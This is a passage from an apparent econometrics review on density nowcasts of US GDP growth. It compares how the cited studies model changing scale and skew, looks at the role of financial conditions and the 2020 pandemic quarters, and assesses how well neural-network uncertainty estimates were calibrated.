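A density can also widen in response to current data without any volatility model. The simplest method of combination, a linear pool, takes a weighted average of several models' densities. If model i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the pool has the variance

Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ is the weighted average of the means. The second term measures disagreement. Suppose two equally weighted models always have a standard deviation of 1.5 annualised points. When both predict growth of 2%, the pool's standard deviation is also 1.5. If new data lead one of them to predict −2%, it rises to 2.5 before anyone knows the outcome.

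This extra width can make the pool too wide. Let D be the average of the disagreement term over many quarters. If each model's variance matches its own average squared error, the average squared error of μ̄ is Σ wᵢσᵢ² − D, because averaging cancels part of the errors. The pool's average variance is Σ wᵢσᵢ² + D, which is too large by 2D. In the example, if the two means usually differ by one point, the pool's standard deviation is about 1.58, while the root mean squared error of μ̄ is about 1.41. Pooling therefore works best when the individual densities are too narrow.

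*Nowcasting GDP in Real Time* (Aastveit, Gerdrup and colleagues, 2014) combined three common classes of model using real-time US data and updated the density after every release. The log score rose almost continuously during the quarter. The best class changed as data arrived, but the combination performed well throughout on both log scores and calibration tests, and it beat selecting a single model. These results support combining models as a safeguard against choosing the wrong one, but they do not isolate the effect of a changing scale.

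Evidence on more elaborate error distributions has the same problem. Mogliani and Simoni (2024), in *Bayesian Bi-level Sparse Group Regressions for Macroeconomic Density Forecasting*, combined models with five kinds of error: constant variance, stochastic volatility, and stochastic volatility with fat tails, with occasional outliers, or with both. They nowcast annualised US growth from 2013 to 2022 using 122 monthly series and revised data. With all the series and three months of data for the quarter, the combined density had a CRPS 30% below that of a simple autoregression (p = 0.01). But the combined density mixes all five kinds of error, and the autoregression did not have the monthly data, so the comparison does not show whether fat tails or a changing scale contributed to the gain. The 40 quarters also include 2020, whose errors can dominate an average CRPS.

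### Gains that shrink in calm samples

Some recent improvements depend heavily on crises. *A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (Chernis, Mumtaz and colleagues, 2025) replaces the straight-line links between factors and series with flexible curves. It evaluates joint density forecasts of US output, employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate using the energy score, a version of the CRPS for several variables. One quarter ahead, the best model improved on a linear factor model with stochastic volatility by nearly 14% over 1992–2023 and by around 9% when the sample stopped in 2019. In the calm years from 1992 to 2007, the flexible models offered practically no improvement at that horizon.

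In those calm years, adding stochastic volatility to otherwise identical models improved the joint score by only 0.5% to 3.6%. Such a small difference can still reflect a sizeable error in scale, because the CRPS and related scores are not very sensitive to a density's width. A normal density whose standard deviation is 30% too large has an expected CRPS only 2% worse than that of the correct density.

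For GDP growth alone, the best one-quarter-ahead model over 1992–2023 had a constant variance. Its CRPS was about 7% lower than that of the linear model with stochastic volatility, but the difference was not significant. Chernis and colleagues let volatility change only in the shocks to the common factors, so the part of GDP growth that the factors do not explain has a constant scale in all their models. This makes their result a weaker test of a changing scale for GDP than the comparison by Carriero and colleagues, which let the variance of GDP's own error change.

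Splitting a short sample into calm and crisis periods leaves even fewer outcomes to compare in each. *Opening the Black Box* (Attolico, 2025) reports 95% intervals around nowcasts of Singapore's GDP growth from 2017:Q1 to 2023:Q2, with separate averages for before, during and after the pandemic. Correct intervals would miss only about 1.3 of the 26 outcomes on average, so coverage cannot show whether the width was right in any one period.

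## Does a changing skew add anything to a changing scale?

The cleanest test of a changing skew is to add it to a model whose scale already changes and keep everything else the same. Most studies instead compare a skewed model with a rival that also differs in its mean, tails or data, so a better score may not be due to the skew. Knowing how much skew could contribute helps in judging the results.

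### How large a gain is possible?

In the earlier example of a missed skew, the correct density was a two-piece normal with a skewness of −0.7. Its expected log score is only 0.05 higher than that of a normal density with the same mean and standard deviation. Its expected CRPS is about 0.8% lower, and its expected quantile score for the 5th percentile is about 1.5% lower. For mild skews, these advantages are roughly proportional to the square of the skewness, so halving the skewness reduces them to about a quarter.

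Gains this small are hard to detect, so a study that finds no improvement does not show that growth is symmetric. Unless the skew is extreme, a gain of 0.3 in log score or 5% in CRPS is too large to come from asymmetry alone, and some of it must come from a better mean, a better width or fatter tails. In some models the skew parameter also moves the mean. A better mean is a real benefit, but a symmetric model with the same mean would have it too.

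### What the studies compared

The dispute began when Adrian and colleagues found that the upper quantiles of GDP growth are stable while the lower ones are volatile. Symmetric densities can produce the same pattern, so evidence on forecast accuracy matters more.

The table lists four studies from earlier sections and two not yet discussed. In *Assessing Asymmetric Macroeconomic Risk*, Lhuissier (2025) extracts a common factor from US GDP, personal income, employment, and manufacturing and trade sales. The location, scale and shape of the factor's shocks each switch independently between two values. In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) asked whether financial variables help to predict any feature of the growth distribution in the United States and twelve other advanced economies.

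| Study | Forecast | Rival | Where the gain appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delle Monache and colleagues | One quarter and one year ahead, 1980–2020 | GARCH with normal errors | Whole density and left tail |
| Renzetti | One quarter ahead, 1995–2019 | Quantile regression with a fitted skewed t | Log score, but not the 5th percentile |
| Lhuissier | One and four quarters ahead, 1992–2019 | The same quantile method; a skewed model of GDP alone | Significant only in recessions |
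| Ferreira and colleagues | One to eight quarters ahead, 1975–2023 | Symmetric stochastic volatility | Whole density, on both sides |
| Schick | Nowcast of the current quarter | GARCH with normal errors | None from skew and fat tails |
| Plagborg-Møller and colleagues | Nowcasts and longer horizons | Models without financial variables | Very little beyond the mean |

All the comparison models allowed the scale to change, so none of the skewed models scored better merely because it was compared with a constant-variance model. The disagreement must come from other differences between the models.

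### A rival with the wrong centre

Delle Monache and colleagues make the strongest case for a changing skew. Every quarter they re-estimated their models on the GDP data available at the time and forecast annualised growth, and they later scored the forecasts against the latest GDP figures. Their own model has a changing skew, fat tails and trends that can drift. They compared it with an autoregression that has normal errors and a GARCH variance. They ran their model both without financial data and with the four components of the NFCI, an index of financial conditions.

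| Difference from the GARCH model | One quarter ahead, no financial data | One quarter ahead, four financial indices | One year ahead, no financial data | One year ahead, four financial indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | −16% | −19% | −28% | −31% |
| Log score (higher is better) | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | −4% | −5% | −9% | −12% |
| Left-tail quantile score (lower is better) | −2% | −10% | −31% | −38% |

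All these differences are significant at the 5% level except the 2% improvement in the quantile score (p = 0.25) and the log-score gain of 0.06 (p = 0.08).

The mean squared errors show that the models differ in location, and the calibration results show the direction. When Delle Monache and colleagues converted the GARCH model's one-quarter-ahead PITs to a normal scale, the values averaged −0.35 with a variance of 0.96. Growth was therefore lower on average than the GARCH densities implied, but their width was about right. Moving each density down by 0.35 of its standard deviation would have raised the average log score by about 0.35²/2, or 0.06. This is half the skewed model's gain without financial data and all of its gain with four indices.

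One year ahead, the GARCH densities were centred too high and were also too narrow, with an average of −0.94 and a variance of 2.0 on the normal scale. Correcting both faults would have added about

½(0.94² + 2.01 − 1 − ln 2.01) = 0.60

to the log score, more than either skewed model gained. These corrections rely on hindsight, but they need no skew.

A likely reason for the bias is the decline in long-run growth, which Delle Monache and colleagues estimate fell from about 4% annualised in the 1970s to about 2.3% in 2020. Their model's drifting trends can follow such a decline, while an ordinary autoregression adjusts only slowly as new data accumulate.

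They would reply that the skew improves the mean, since they attribute about two-thirds of the decline in long-run growth to a fall in skew. They also report that their gains come from changes in asymmetry rather than from a constant asymmetry, and that the results hold when 2020 is excluded. This is the best evidence for their position, but it doesn't separate the effect of the density's shape from that of its mean, because the skew also moves the mean in their model, and holding the skew constant may make the mean less responsive.

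A changing skew has a clearer advantage in the upper tail. After a large negative error, a GARCH model widens the density on both sides. In 2009:Q2, the GARCH model's predicted average growth in the worst 5% of outcomes was at its lowest, and its predicted average in the best 5% was at its highest. The skewed model could predict a deep slump without also predicting a boom, and its upper tail was less erratic.

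For growth-at-risk one quarter ahead, however, most of the improvement came from the financial indices. Adding skew, fat tails and drifting trends improved the left-tail quantile score by only 2%, and adding the indices raised the improvement to 10%. In and around recessions, the improvements were 8% (p = 0.07) and 18% (p = 0.01). These periods include the three quarters before and after each official recession, so nobody could have identified them at the time.

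### Beating the quantile method

Some of the other gains are relative to the quantile method of Adrian and colleagues, which can also produce changing scale and skew. These comparisons test how to estimate a changing density, not whether its skew should change.

Renzetti compared four versions of the skewed stochastic volatility model with the quantile method over 100 quarters. The single-equation version with skewed t shocks had a log score 0.35 higher than the quantile method (p = 0.03), but its CRPS was only 4% better (p = 0.87) and its quantile score for the 5th percentile was 3% worse. A model with a better left tail should have done better on the 5th percentile. The version with the best quantile score improved on the quantile method by 3%, which was not significant.

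The estimated effect of financial conditions in this model also cannot show that skew responds to them better than scale does. A one-unit rise in the NFCI lowers the shape parameter by 0.26 on average, so tighter conditions make the density more negatively skewed. But Renzetti deliberately kept the NFCI out of the volatility equation, because there it would affect both tails equally. The NFCI can therefore change the mean and the skew but not the scale.

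Delle Monache and colleagues also compared their model, including the four financial indices, with the quantile method. One quarter ahead, their model's log score was better by an average of 2.47 per quarter, but its CRPS was only 1.7% lower (p = 0.22) and its CRPS weighted towards the left tail was 0.6% higher. Over 164 quarters the log-score differences add up to about 406, of which about 378 come from 2000 onwards. Differences this large mean that the quantile method gave almost no probability to a few outcomes, most likely in 2020. They provide little evidence about which model had the better skew in ordinary recessions.

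Lhuissier avoids this problem by stopping in 2019, but uses revised data. Over all 112 quarters, the factor model's one-quarter-ahead log score was 0.01 worse than the quantile method's and 0.02 better than that of a skewed model using GDP alone. Neither difference was close to significant. In recessions, the factor model beat the quantile method by 0.77 (p = 0.06) and the GDP-only model by 0.91 (p = 0.03), and its quantile scores for the 5th percentile were about half those of the other two.

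If about ten of the 112 quarters were in recession, these figures imply that the factor model's log score in the other quarters was about 0.09 worse than the quantile method's and 0.06 worse than the GDP-only model's. A forecaster who is simply more pessimistic would also score better in recessions and worse in other quarters. Lhuissier's model may do more than add pessimism, since its 5th-percentile score was 10% to 21% lower over the whole period, but those differences were not significant either.

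In the 2001 recession, the model's probability of a contraction in the next quarter rose to about 50%. The GDP-only model's peaked at 20%, and the quantile method's hardly moved because financial conditions had changed little. The chance of growth below zero depends mainly on the density's location, and the GDP-only model had skew too. This suggests that the model's advantage came more from its data on employment, income and sales than from skew.

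Symmetric models also do well against the quantile method. As Renzetti notes, Carriero and colleagues found that a vector autoregression with stochastic volatility forecasts tail risks about as well as quantile regression. Schick reports that Brownlees and Souza used a GARCH model for a panel of countries at horizons of one quarter or more, and that it usually forecast the lower tail better than quantile regressions that included the NFCI. When they estimated the error distribution without assuming a shape, they found moderately fat tails but no significant skew.

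Models on both sides of the question have therefore matched or beaten quantile regression. Quantile regression estimates each part of the density separately and has few recessions to learn from, so its errors may come more from noisy estimation than from treating skew wrongly. The calibration results are consistent with this. Delle Monache and colleagues rejected the calibration of the quantile method's densities one quarter ahead but not that of their own, and Lhuissier's PIT charts also show signs of miscalibration for the quantile method.

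### The same model with and without skew

Ferreira and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of skew alone. They estimated separate models of output growth, inflation and a credit spread for the United States, with data from 1875, and for the United Kingdom, with data from 1920. One rival model has the same three variables and a changing volatility that can affect their means, but its shocks have no skew. The skewed model adds skew to the shocks and also lets it affect the means, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing the density's shape from the effect of shifting its location.

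For US output one quarter ahead, the skewed model's CRPS was 3.6% lower (p below 0.01), although its root mean squared error was 1% higher. The gain therefore came from the density rather than the point forecast. The CRPS fell by 3.2% when weighted towards the left tail and by 4.1% when weighted towards the right, so the gain did not come mainly from the left side. When the weights emphasised both tails over the centre, the skewed model was 3% worse, but that difference was not significant.

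This pattern is more consistent with a difference in width than with a longer left tail. Ferreira and colleagues find that the symmetric model's densities are generally wider, especially after the Second World War, and conclude that the model overstates uncertainty. The US data include two world wars and the Great Depression, which could easily cause a model to overestimate later volatility. A narrower symmetric density would also correct this overstatement.

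The results by period support the same conclusion. The next table compares the two models for US output, averaging over horizons of one to eight quarters. A published difference of 1% in log score is taken to mean 0.01 points.

| Period | Change in log score per quarter from adding skew | Root mean squared error relative to the symmetric model |
|---|---|---|
| 1975:Q2–1984:Q4 | −0.05 | 0.98 |
| 1981:Q3–1983:Q2 only | −0.15 | 1.13 |
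| 1985:Q1–2007:Q4 | +0.14 | 0.91 |
| 2008:Q1–2014:Q4 | +0.03 | 0.99 |

The skewed model's largest gain in log score, 0.14, came in the calm decades, when its point forecasts were also better, with errors 9% smaller. If both models' densities had the right width for their own errors, the smaller errors would raise the log score by ln(1/0.91), or about 0.1, which is most of the gain. The skewed model did worse than the other model in the disinflation of the early 1980s, which included a deep recession. It did far worse in the pandemic quarters, which dominate the average log score for the whole period.

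A second comparison model has changing volatility and skew, but neither affects the means of the three variables. For US output one quarter ahead, its CRPS was about 2% lower than the full model's. Letting volatility and skew feed back into growth therefore did not improve the density forecast of growth at that horizon, although it helped with inflation and in some other periods.

The UK results are less consistent. One quarter ahead, the full model's root mean squared error for output was 8% lower than the symmetric model's, and its tail-weighted CRPS was 7% lower, but neither difference was significant. Averaged over all horizons, the full model's tail-weighted CRPS was 22% lower in 1990–92, when Britain was in recession and then left the European exchange rate mechanism. It was 9% higher in 2007–12, which also included a recession, so the results don't show a consistent benefit in recessions.

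Ferreira and colleagues conclude that skew is especially valuable under stress. Part of their evidence is a log score multiplied by a weight on the tails, which is an improper scoring rule. Their unweighted scores and weighted CRPS are safer evidence, and for output these show no consistent advantage for the skewed model over the symmetric one in crises.

### Does skew help once the quarter has begun?

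The studies discussed so far forecast at least one quarter ahead. A nowcaster can also use data for the current quarter, which should make modelling skew less useful if the skew comes from doubt about whether a recession has started. In the earlier mixture of two normal densities, skewness was only −0.1 once the chance of a recession reached 90%, and modelling a skew that small improves the expected log score by about 0.001.

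This would explain why adding skew and fat tails did not improve Schick's nowcasts, which combine the survey median with a GARCH scale. The survey usually comes out in the sixth or seventh week of the quarter. Schick cautions that growth may be asymmetric even though a more flexible distribution has no clear benefit at this horizon. Skew could still help one quarter ahead, before the survey's forecasters have seen data for the quarter.

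Labonne, however, uses a large monthly dataset and concludes in the published version that common factors for scale and shape give more reliable measures of uncertainty and make nowcasts more precise when macroeconomic uncertainty peaks. This result bears most directly on whether skew helps in a recession, because the model uses data for the current quarter to estimate asymmetry. But the conclusion is about the two factors together, so it does not show how much the shape factor contributed.

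The difference between Schick and Labonne may also come from how quickly skew can respond. Labonne's shape factor can respond directly to weak monthly releases. Schick tested more flexible errors around a survey forecast, which already reflects many of those releases. If weak releases promptly lower the survey median, they shift the density's location and leave less for skew to explain.

### What financial conditions add

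Much of the case for skew depends on financial conditions, and the studies differ in what other data they use. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues observed that the NFCI and an index of real activity move closely together. An index that appears to predict the left tail may therefore repeat information already in employment and production data. To check this, they used one factor for the movements that financial and real variables share and another for the part of the financial data unrelated to those movements.

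They then forecast the growth distribution with quantile regressions, and separately estimated a parametric model to measure how uncertain the distribution's mean, scale and skew were. Financial variables added little to the forecasts or the fit beyond real indicators. This was also true of nowcasts that accounted for release dates, even though financial data come out sooner than most other data. Business surveys are almost as timely and move closely with the rest of the economy. When the model could choose individual variables, credit spreads and the volume of credit added no more than the indexes did.

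Delle Monache and colleagues did not control for monthly real indicators in this way. They added the financial indices to a model whose only other input was past GDP growth, so the indices may have stood in for data on employment, orders or production. The same may be true of the quarterly model that Castelnuovo and Mori improved with monthly financial data. These results are consistent with those of Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, because financial data can help a forecaster who has little other data but be redundant once a full set of monthly indicators is included.

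Schick's nowcasts support this reading. Schick used weekly reconstructions of the NFCI as it would have stood at the time, which kept later revisions out of the model. The index added little once the survey forecasts were available in the middle of the quarter. Financial conditions are therefore most likely to help a nowcaster in the first weeks of the quarter, before that quarter's survey is out and while most monthly series still describe the previous quarter.

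Lhuissier provides separate evidence that skew does not depend on financial data. The factor model contains no financial variables, yet its estimated skew falls in recessions and tends to fall before they begin. Its measure of downside risk rose in 2001 even though financial conditions gave almost no warning. If skew really does change, financial stress may be only one of the things that accompany the change.

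Delle Monache and colleagues estimate that measures of financial risk drive most of the changes in scale, while leverage, especially among households and nonfinancial firms, drives most of the changes in skew. They identify rising household debt as the main source of the increase in downside risk in the early 2000s. This is harder to reconcile with Plagborg-Møller and colleagues' finding that credit volumes add almost nothing. The early 2000s are also a single episode, and estimates based on the whole sample reflect the crisis that followed.

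More detailed financial data helped at short horizons. When Delle Monache and colleagues replaced the four indices with a selection from the NFCI's 105 indicators, the CRPS one quarter ahead fell by a further 8.5% over 2000–2019 and the log score rose by 0.10. The mean squared error fell by 10%, so part of the gain again came from location. One year ahead, the further improvement in CRPS was 4% and not significant. The two sides are fairly close on horizons, since neither offers strong evidence that financial data improve the shape of a density far in advance.

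Plagborg-Møller and colleagues find that everything beyond the mean, including scale, is poorly estimated, so their result does not favour a symmetric model with a changing variance over a skewed one. This need not conflict with the gains from stochastic volatility in the previous section, which came largely from adapting to a slow decline in volatility that a model can estimate from past errors. It is much harder to predict from current indicators that the next quarter will be unusually uncertain.

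### What remains in dispute

Even after allowing for these differences, the studies disagree about whether the density for a single quarter becomes more skewed in a recession. Delle Monache and colleagues find that it does, and Lhuissier's estimates support this. Lhuissier's shape parameter is 8.3 in one state and −5.4 in the other, with 90% intervals that are far apart, and the negative state coincides with every US recession since 1960. However, Ferreira and colleagues estimate weak and imprecise skew for US output, which counts against an increase in skew, as do the symmetric-shock models of Carriero and colleagues.

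Some of this reflects what each model allows. Lhuissier's model has two shape states, one estimated to have positive skew and the other negative. It has no state for a symmetric quarter, so it can represent one only by putting probability on both states. A large swing between positive and negative skew is therefore partly built into the results. In Ferreira and colleagues' model, skew drifts, so it can stay near zero when the evidence is weak.

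The estimates of skew also conflict. Lhuissier's measure of skew for the whole economy has a correlation of only 0.38 with the skew from the GDP-only version of the same model. After 2009, the quantile method often estimates a negative skew for GDP growth, while Lhuissier's measure is mostly positive. In the 1990s, the quantile method shows almost no skew, while Lhuissier's measure is at a record high. The measures need not match exactly because the variables differ, but a nowcaster would have received opposite signals about the balance of risks from these methods, even though they all find negative skew in recessions.

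Scale and skew also tend to move together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Castelnuovo and Mori find that unexpected increases in uncertainty come with more negative skew and a fall in activity, so in a recession the mean, scale and skew of the density may all change within a quarter or two. Since a symmetric model can match most of the movement in the lower tail, the two explanations differ most in the upper tail, where the symmetric model assigns more probability to a strong rebound. Among ordinary recessions, 2009 is the clearest example of that difference in these studies, but one rebound is not enough to show which explanation is right.

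## What did density nowcasts show in 2020?

In BEA's advance estimates, annualised US growth was −4.8% in the first quarter of 2020, −32.9% in the second and +33.1% in the third. The quarterly rates were about −1.2%, −9.5% and +7.4%. These quarters are an extreme test of whether scale and skew can respond in time. They are hard to learn from because they form a single episode, and one miss can determine an average score.

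### What data showed by early April

The first quarter was hard to nowcast because the economy shut down in its last weeks, before most monthly data could show it. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues used their real-time quantile regressions to produce densities on the first business days of February, March and April 2020. One version used only nonfinancial data, and the other also used financial data.

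The densities without financial data hardly moved between February and April. Those with financial data shifted towards lower growth on 1 April, both for the first two quarters of 2020 and for a year ahead. Financial data were the model's only March figures on that date, since surveys and production data still ended in February. The shift was in the right direction, but no density came close to the actual fall in GDP.

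Plagborg-Møller and colleagues had found that financial variables gave no such early signal in 2008. They attribute the difference to what other data were available. When their model updated its nowcast for 2008:Q4 in January 2009, real data for October and November already showed a decline, so financial data for December only confirmed it. In 2020, no real data yet showed a decline when the financial data worsened. Even then the lead was short, because financial indicators began to deteriorate in late February, days before several states took drastic measures. The 2020 case supports using financial data for a few weeks when no other data are available. It provides little evidence about skew, since the main change was in location.

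A few days later, employment data for March came out. *Capturing GDP nowcast uncertainty in real time* (Labonne, 2020, extended in 2021 to cover the recovery) nowcasts GDP with one monthly series, an index of total weekly hours worked. Growth in hours has a correlation of 0.78 with GDP growth in normal times and 0.93 in recessions. The sizes of their deviations from average have correlations of 0.76 and 0.94. This suggests that an unusually large surprise in hours should widen the density for GDP.

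### Six models of GDP and hours

Labonne compared six versions of the model. All of them have a common location factor, but they differ in whether the scale and skew can change and whether the hours series has fat tails. The last column of the table gives the sum of each version's log scores for GDP growth from 1973 to mid-2021, with parameters estimated from the same data. A higher sum means a better fit.

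| Model | Scale | Skew | Fat tails in hours | Log likelihood for GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed t | Changing | Changing | Yes | −163.2 |
| Skewed normal | Changing | Changing | No | −155.7 |
| Student's t | Changing | None | Yes | −149.1 |
| Normal | Changing | None | No | −159.2 |
| Student's t | Constant | None | Yes | −181.3 |
| Normal | Constant | None | No | −226.9 |

Letting the scale change improves the fit by 68 points without fat tails and by 32 with them. Adding a changing skew then improves it by 3.5 points in one case and worsens it by 14 in the other. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models with skew, because the hours series had to enter them as three-month growth rates to share a skew factor with GDP, whereas the models without skew could use monthly growth. Still, over nearly fifty years, a changing scale mattered far more for GDP than a changing skew.

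The real-time test began with the data available in March 2020. Labonne re-estimated every model each month, produced four nowcasts per quarter and scored them against the advance estimate. Labonne averaged the results separately for the first two quarters of 2020 and the four quarters that followed.

In the first phase, the models with changing skew tended to have better log scores, especially late in the nowcasting window. This advantage came from 2020:Q1, when their densities showed a clear negative skew about four weeks before the advance estimate and only these models captured the start of the downturn. The models with a changing scale but no skew produced better forecasts for 2020:Q2. They also did better during the recovery, which Labonne attributes mainly to their use of monthly hours. No version was best throughout, and Labonne suggests combining them.

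Skew might have helped in 2020:Q1, when a recession might have just begun, because by April it was clear that growth would be close to zero or negative, but the size of the fall was very uncertain.

However, part of the better score may come from a lower mean instead of the density's shape. The size of the gain is unclear because Labonne plots the average log scores without giving numbers. The design also benefited from hindsight. Labonne removed persistence from the common location factor because this helps with extraordinary events such as the pandemic, but a forecaster in March 2020 would have had little reason to do so.

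Fat tails were a drawback in this episode. The model with constant scale and a fat-tailed hours series barely changed its nowcasts or their width, because it discounted the collapse in hours as an outlier. Delle Monache and colleagues credited the same kind of discounting for their model's stability in 2020. The two findings are compatible because discounting protects later densities from one freak observation but delays the response when the observation carries real information about the current quarter.

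In slides for a June 2021 European Central Bank conference, *Capturing GDP nowcast uncertainty in real time*, Labonne concluded that the gain from a changing skew outweighs the precision lost by converting hours to quarterly growth. The results support this for the onset but not for the recovery. In the later published paper, which uses more monthly series and runs from February 2007 to April 2023, Labonne credits the shape factor with helping to capture both the downturn and the recovery. The skewed models in the slides may therefore have performed poorly in the recovery because they relied on one converted series, but the two versions differ in too many ways to be sure.

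### Densities from neural networks

Németh and Hadházi make the most direct claim about skew. Unlike Labonne, they publish the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each density for the two most extreme quarters. Their network compresses all the FRED-MD series into a few combinations and applies the same filters to successive months of data. They fill in missing months by extrapolating each series from its own latest value.

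An ordinary neural network produces a single prediction from a given set of data because its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, are fixed after training. Németh and Hadházi use two methods to get many predictions from the same data.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons, the network's processing units, during training. It was originally a way to prevent overfitting, since a network that may lose any neuron cannot rely heavily on a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues the random switching after training, so each pass through the network leaves out a different set of neurons and gives a slightly different prediction of growth.

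Bayes by Backprop gives each weight a normal distribution instead of a single value:

w = μ + σε,

where ε is a standard normal draw. Training chooses the means μ and standard deviations σ that minimise the average over sampled weights of

log q(w) − log P(w) − log P(D | w).

q is the distribution of weights during training, P(w) is the distribution assumed beforehand, and P(D | w) measures how well the weights fit the data D. The first two terms penalise differences between q and P(w), while the third rewards a good fit. The method doubles the number of parameters to train. The forecaster then draws sets of weights from q and makes a prediction with each set.

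Németh and Hadházi compute their published statistics from 100 predictions per density. They use the average prediction as the point nowcast, and the predictions' standard deviation and skew as the density's scale and skew.

### Why the densities are too narrow in calm years

The predictions differ only because the networks that made them differ, so their spread shows how much the networks disagree. Actual growth also differs from what even the best network would predict. If growth is y = f(x, w) + e, where f is the network's output for data x and weights w, and e is an error independent of the weights, the variance of the density should be

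Var(y) = Var(f) + Var(e).

The densities of Németh and Hadházi include only the first term. Suppose that in a calm quarter the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points and e has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct standard deviation is then 0.54, so an interval of two stated standard deviations (0.4 points) on either side of the mean would cover only 54% of outcomes instead of about 95%.

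Németh and Hadházi report that before the pandemic, both methods had much narrower intervals than the dynamic factor model they used as a benchmark, and growth fell outside the narrower intervals in several quarters. The factor model's intervals had a constant width and missed only two of the 44 outcomes from 2012 to 2022, about as many as correctly calibrated intervals would miss on average.

The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how much wider the densities should have been. Outside 2020:Q2 and 2020:Q3, the errors in Bayes by Backprop's first nowcast of each quarter were typically about 0.6 quarterly percentage points. Yet in April 2020, when there was already more reason for doubt than in a calm year, its density had a standard deviation of only 0.29. For dropout, the corresponding figures are 0.55 and 0.48.

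With dropout, the spread also depends on the dropout rate p, which is the probability of switching off each neuron. In the simplest case, where the prediction is a weighted sum of inputs and dropout applies to those inputs, the mean and variance of the predictions are

mean = Σ wᵢxᵢ and variance = [p/(1 − p)] Σ wᵢ²xᵢ².

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 with the same weights would triple the standard deviation. Researchers usually choose p to make point predictions accurate, and there is no reason that value should also give the right uncertainty about GDP.

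### Twelve densities for two quarters

The table gives the mean, standard deviation and skewness of each density, using the edition of FRED-MD released in the month shown. All figures are for quarterly growth. The error is the outcome minus the mean, using Németh and Hadházi's outcomes of −8.22 for 2020:Q2 and 7.47 for 2020:Q3. Their paper reports neither log scores nor the CRPS for any quarter, so the log scores here (higher is better) were approximated for this comparison by treating every density as normal.

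| Method and date in 2020 | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness | Error | Miss in standard deviations | Approximate log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, April, for Q2 | −0.66 | 0.48 | −0.43 | −7.56 | −15.8 | −124 |
| Dropout, May, for Q2 | −9.28 | 3.67 | −0.36 | +1.06 | +0.3 | −2.3 |
| Dropout, June, for Q2 | −8.43 | 3.15 | −0.60 | +0.21 | +0.1 | −2.1 |
| Dropout, July, for Q3 | 8.56 | 2.83 | +0.72 | −1.08 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
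| Dropout, August, for Q3 | 9.62 | 2.92 | +0.65 | −2.15 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Dropout, September, for Q3 | 8.36 | 2.43 | +0.57 | −0.89 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| Backprop, April, for Q2 | −0.06 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −8.16 | −28.4 | −404 |
| Backprop, May, for Q2 | −5.71 | 1.81 | −0.42 | −2.51 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| Backprop, June, for Q2 | −8.14 | 2.66 | −0.22 | −0.08 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Backprop, July, for Q3 | −1.07 | 1.23 | −0.24 | +8.55 | +6.9 | −25.2 |
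| Backprop, August, for Q3 | 4.10 | 2.39 | +0.02 | +3.37 | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| Backprop, September, for Q3 | 6.78 | 1.78 | +0.06 | +0.70 | +0.4 | −1.6 |

In April 2020 neither density showed any sign of the coming collapse. Dropout's mean was −0.66% with a standard deviation of 0.48, so actual growth was almost 16 standard deviations below the mean. The April edition of FRED-MD usually ends with March data, and the values extrapolated for April could not reflect the shutdown. A forecaster relying on the density's width would have concluded that the quarter was fairly predictable.

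Adding the missing error term, which matters most in ordinary quarters, would not have solved this. A term with a standard deviation of 0.55 would have raised the standard deviation of dropout's April density to 0.73, and growth would still have been ten standard deviations away. In June, it would have raised the standard deviation only from 3.15 to 3.20.

By May the dropout density was more than seven times as wide, but its mean had already fallen to −9.3%. The formula above suggests why the two moved together. If all the inputs become ten times as large, so do the standard deviation and the mean's distance from its normal value. The published figures fit this pattern closely. In the factor model, quarterly growth is about 0.7% when the common factor is at its average of zero. At all six dates, the dropout density's standard deviation was between 32% and 37% of the distance from 0.7% to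 the density's mean.

For Bayes by Backprop, the same ratio varied more, between 28% and 70%. The standard deviation of its density rose to 1.23 in July, while its mean was only −1.1%. Growth was then 7.5%, almost seven standard deviations above that mean.

Németh and Hadházi liken this behaviour to that of a stochastic volatility model, but such a model widens the density after large errors, while the network's wide densities were mainly a response to extreme inputs. The network's weights for the 2020:Q3 nowcasts were estimated on data up to 2018:Q2, because the latest eight quarters were used only to decide when to stop training. Responding to extreme inputs could be useful if the inputs became unusual before the mean moved, but with dropout in 2020 the width added little information beyond the mean.

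### Did the skew point to the error?

If skew predicts the direction of the nowcast error, as Németh and Hadházi suggest, growth should be below the nowcast mean when the skew is negative and above it when the skew is positive.

For dropout, growth fell on the side of the mean suggested by the skew at one of the six dates, in April, when almost any sensible density would have missed on the same side. In May and June the skew was negative, but growth came in slightly above the mean. The paper's strongest evidence of skew comes from July, August and September, when the values were positive, from 0.57 to 0.72, but growth was below the mean every time.

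Bayes by Backprop did better, with five matches out of six. But three of those five skews were smaller than 0.1 in size, and the June error was only −0.08. Together, the two methods had six matches out of twelve.

The score also depends on the point nowcast, because negative skew makes outcomes more likely to fall below the mode, but not below the mean. For dropout, using the median gives two matches instead of one. The paper doesn't report modes, but a common rule of thumb puts the mode at three times the median minus twice the mean. With modes estimated this way, dropout's skew matches the error in five of the six cases, although two of those matches depend on errors of only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

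### The outcome matters too

The choice of GDP figure can reverse the conclusion. Németh and Hadházi describe their outcome of −8.22 as the percentage change in GDP, but it appears to be log growth from revised data. Log growth is 100 times the change in the natural logarithm of GDP. It is close to percentage growth when changes are small, but not in 2020. As log growth, −8.22 corresponds to a quarterly fall of 7.9% and an annualised fall of 28.0%.

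BEA's advance estimate was an annualised −32.9%, which is a quarterly fall of 9.5%, or log growth of −10.0. Dropout's means of −9.28 in May and −8.43 in June were both too high compared with that estimate. Using it makes both errors negative, the same sign as the skew, so the number of times dropout's skew and error match in sign rises from one to three.

The advance estimate for the third quarter, +33.1%, is equivalent to log growth of 7.1, which is again below all three dropout means. Measured against the advance estimates, dropout's skew was therefore in the right direction at every date in the downturn and in the wrong direction at every date in the rebound.

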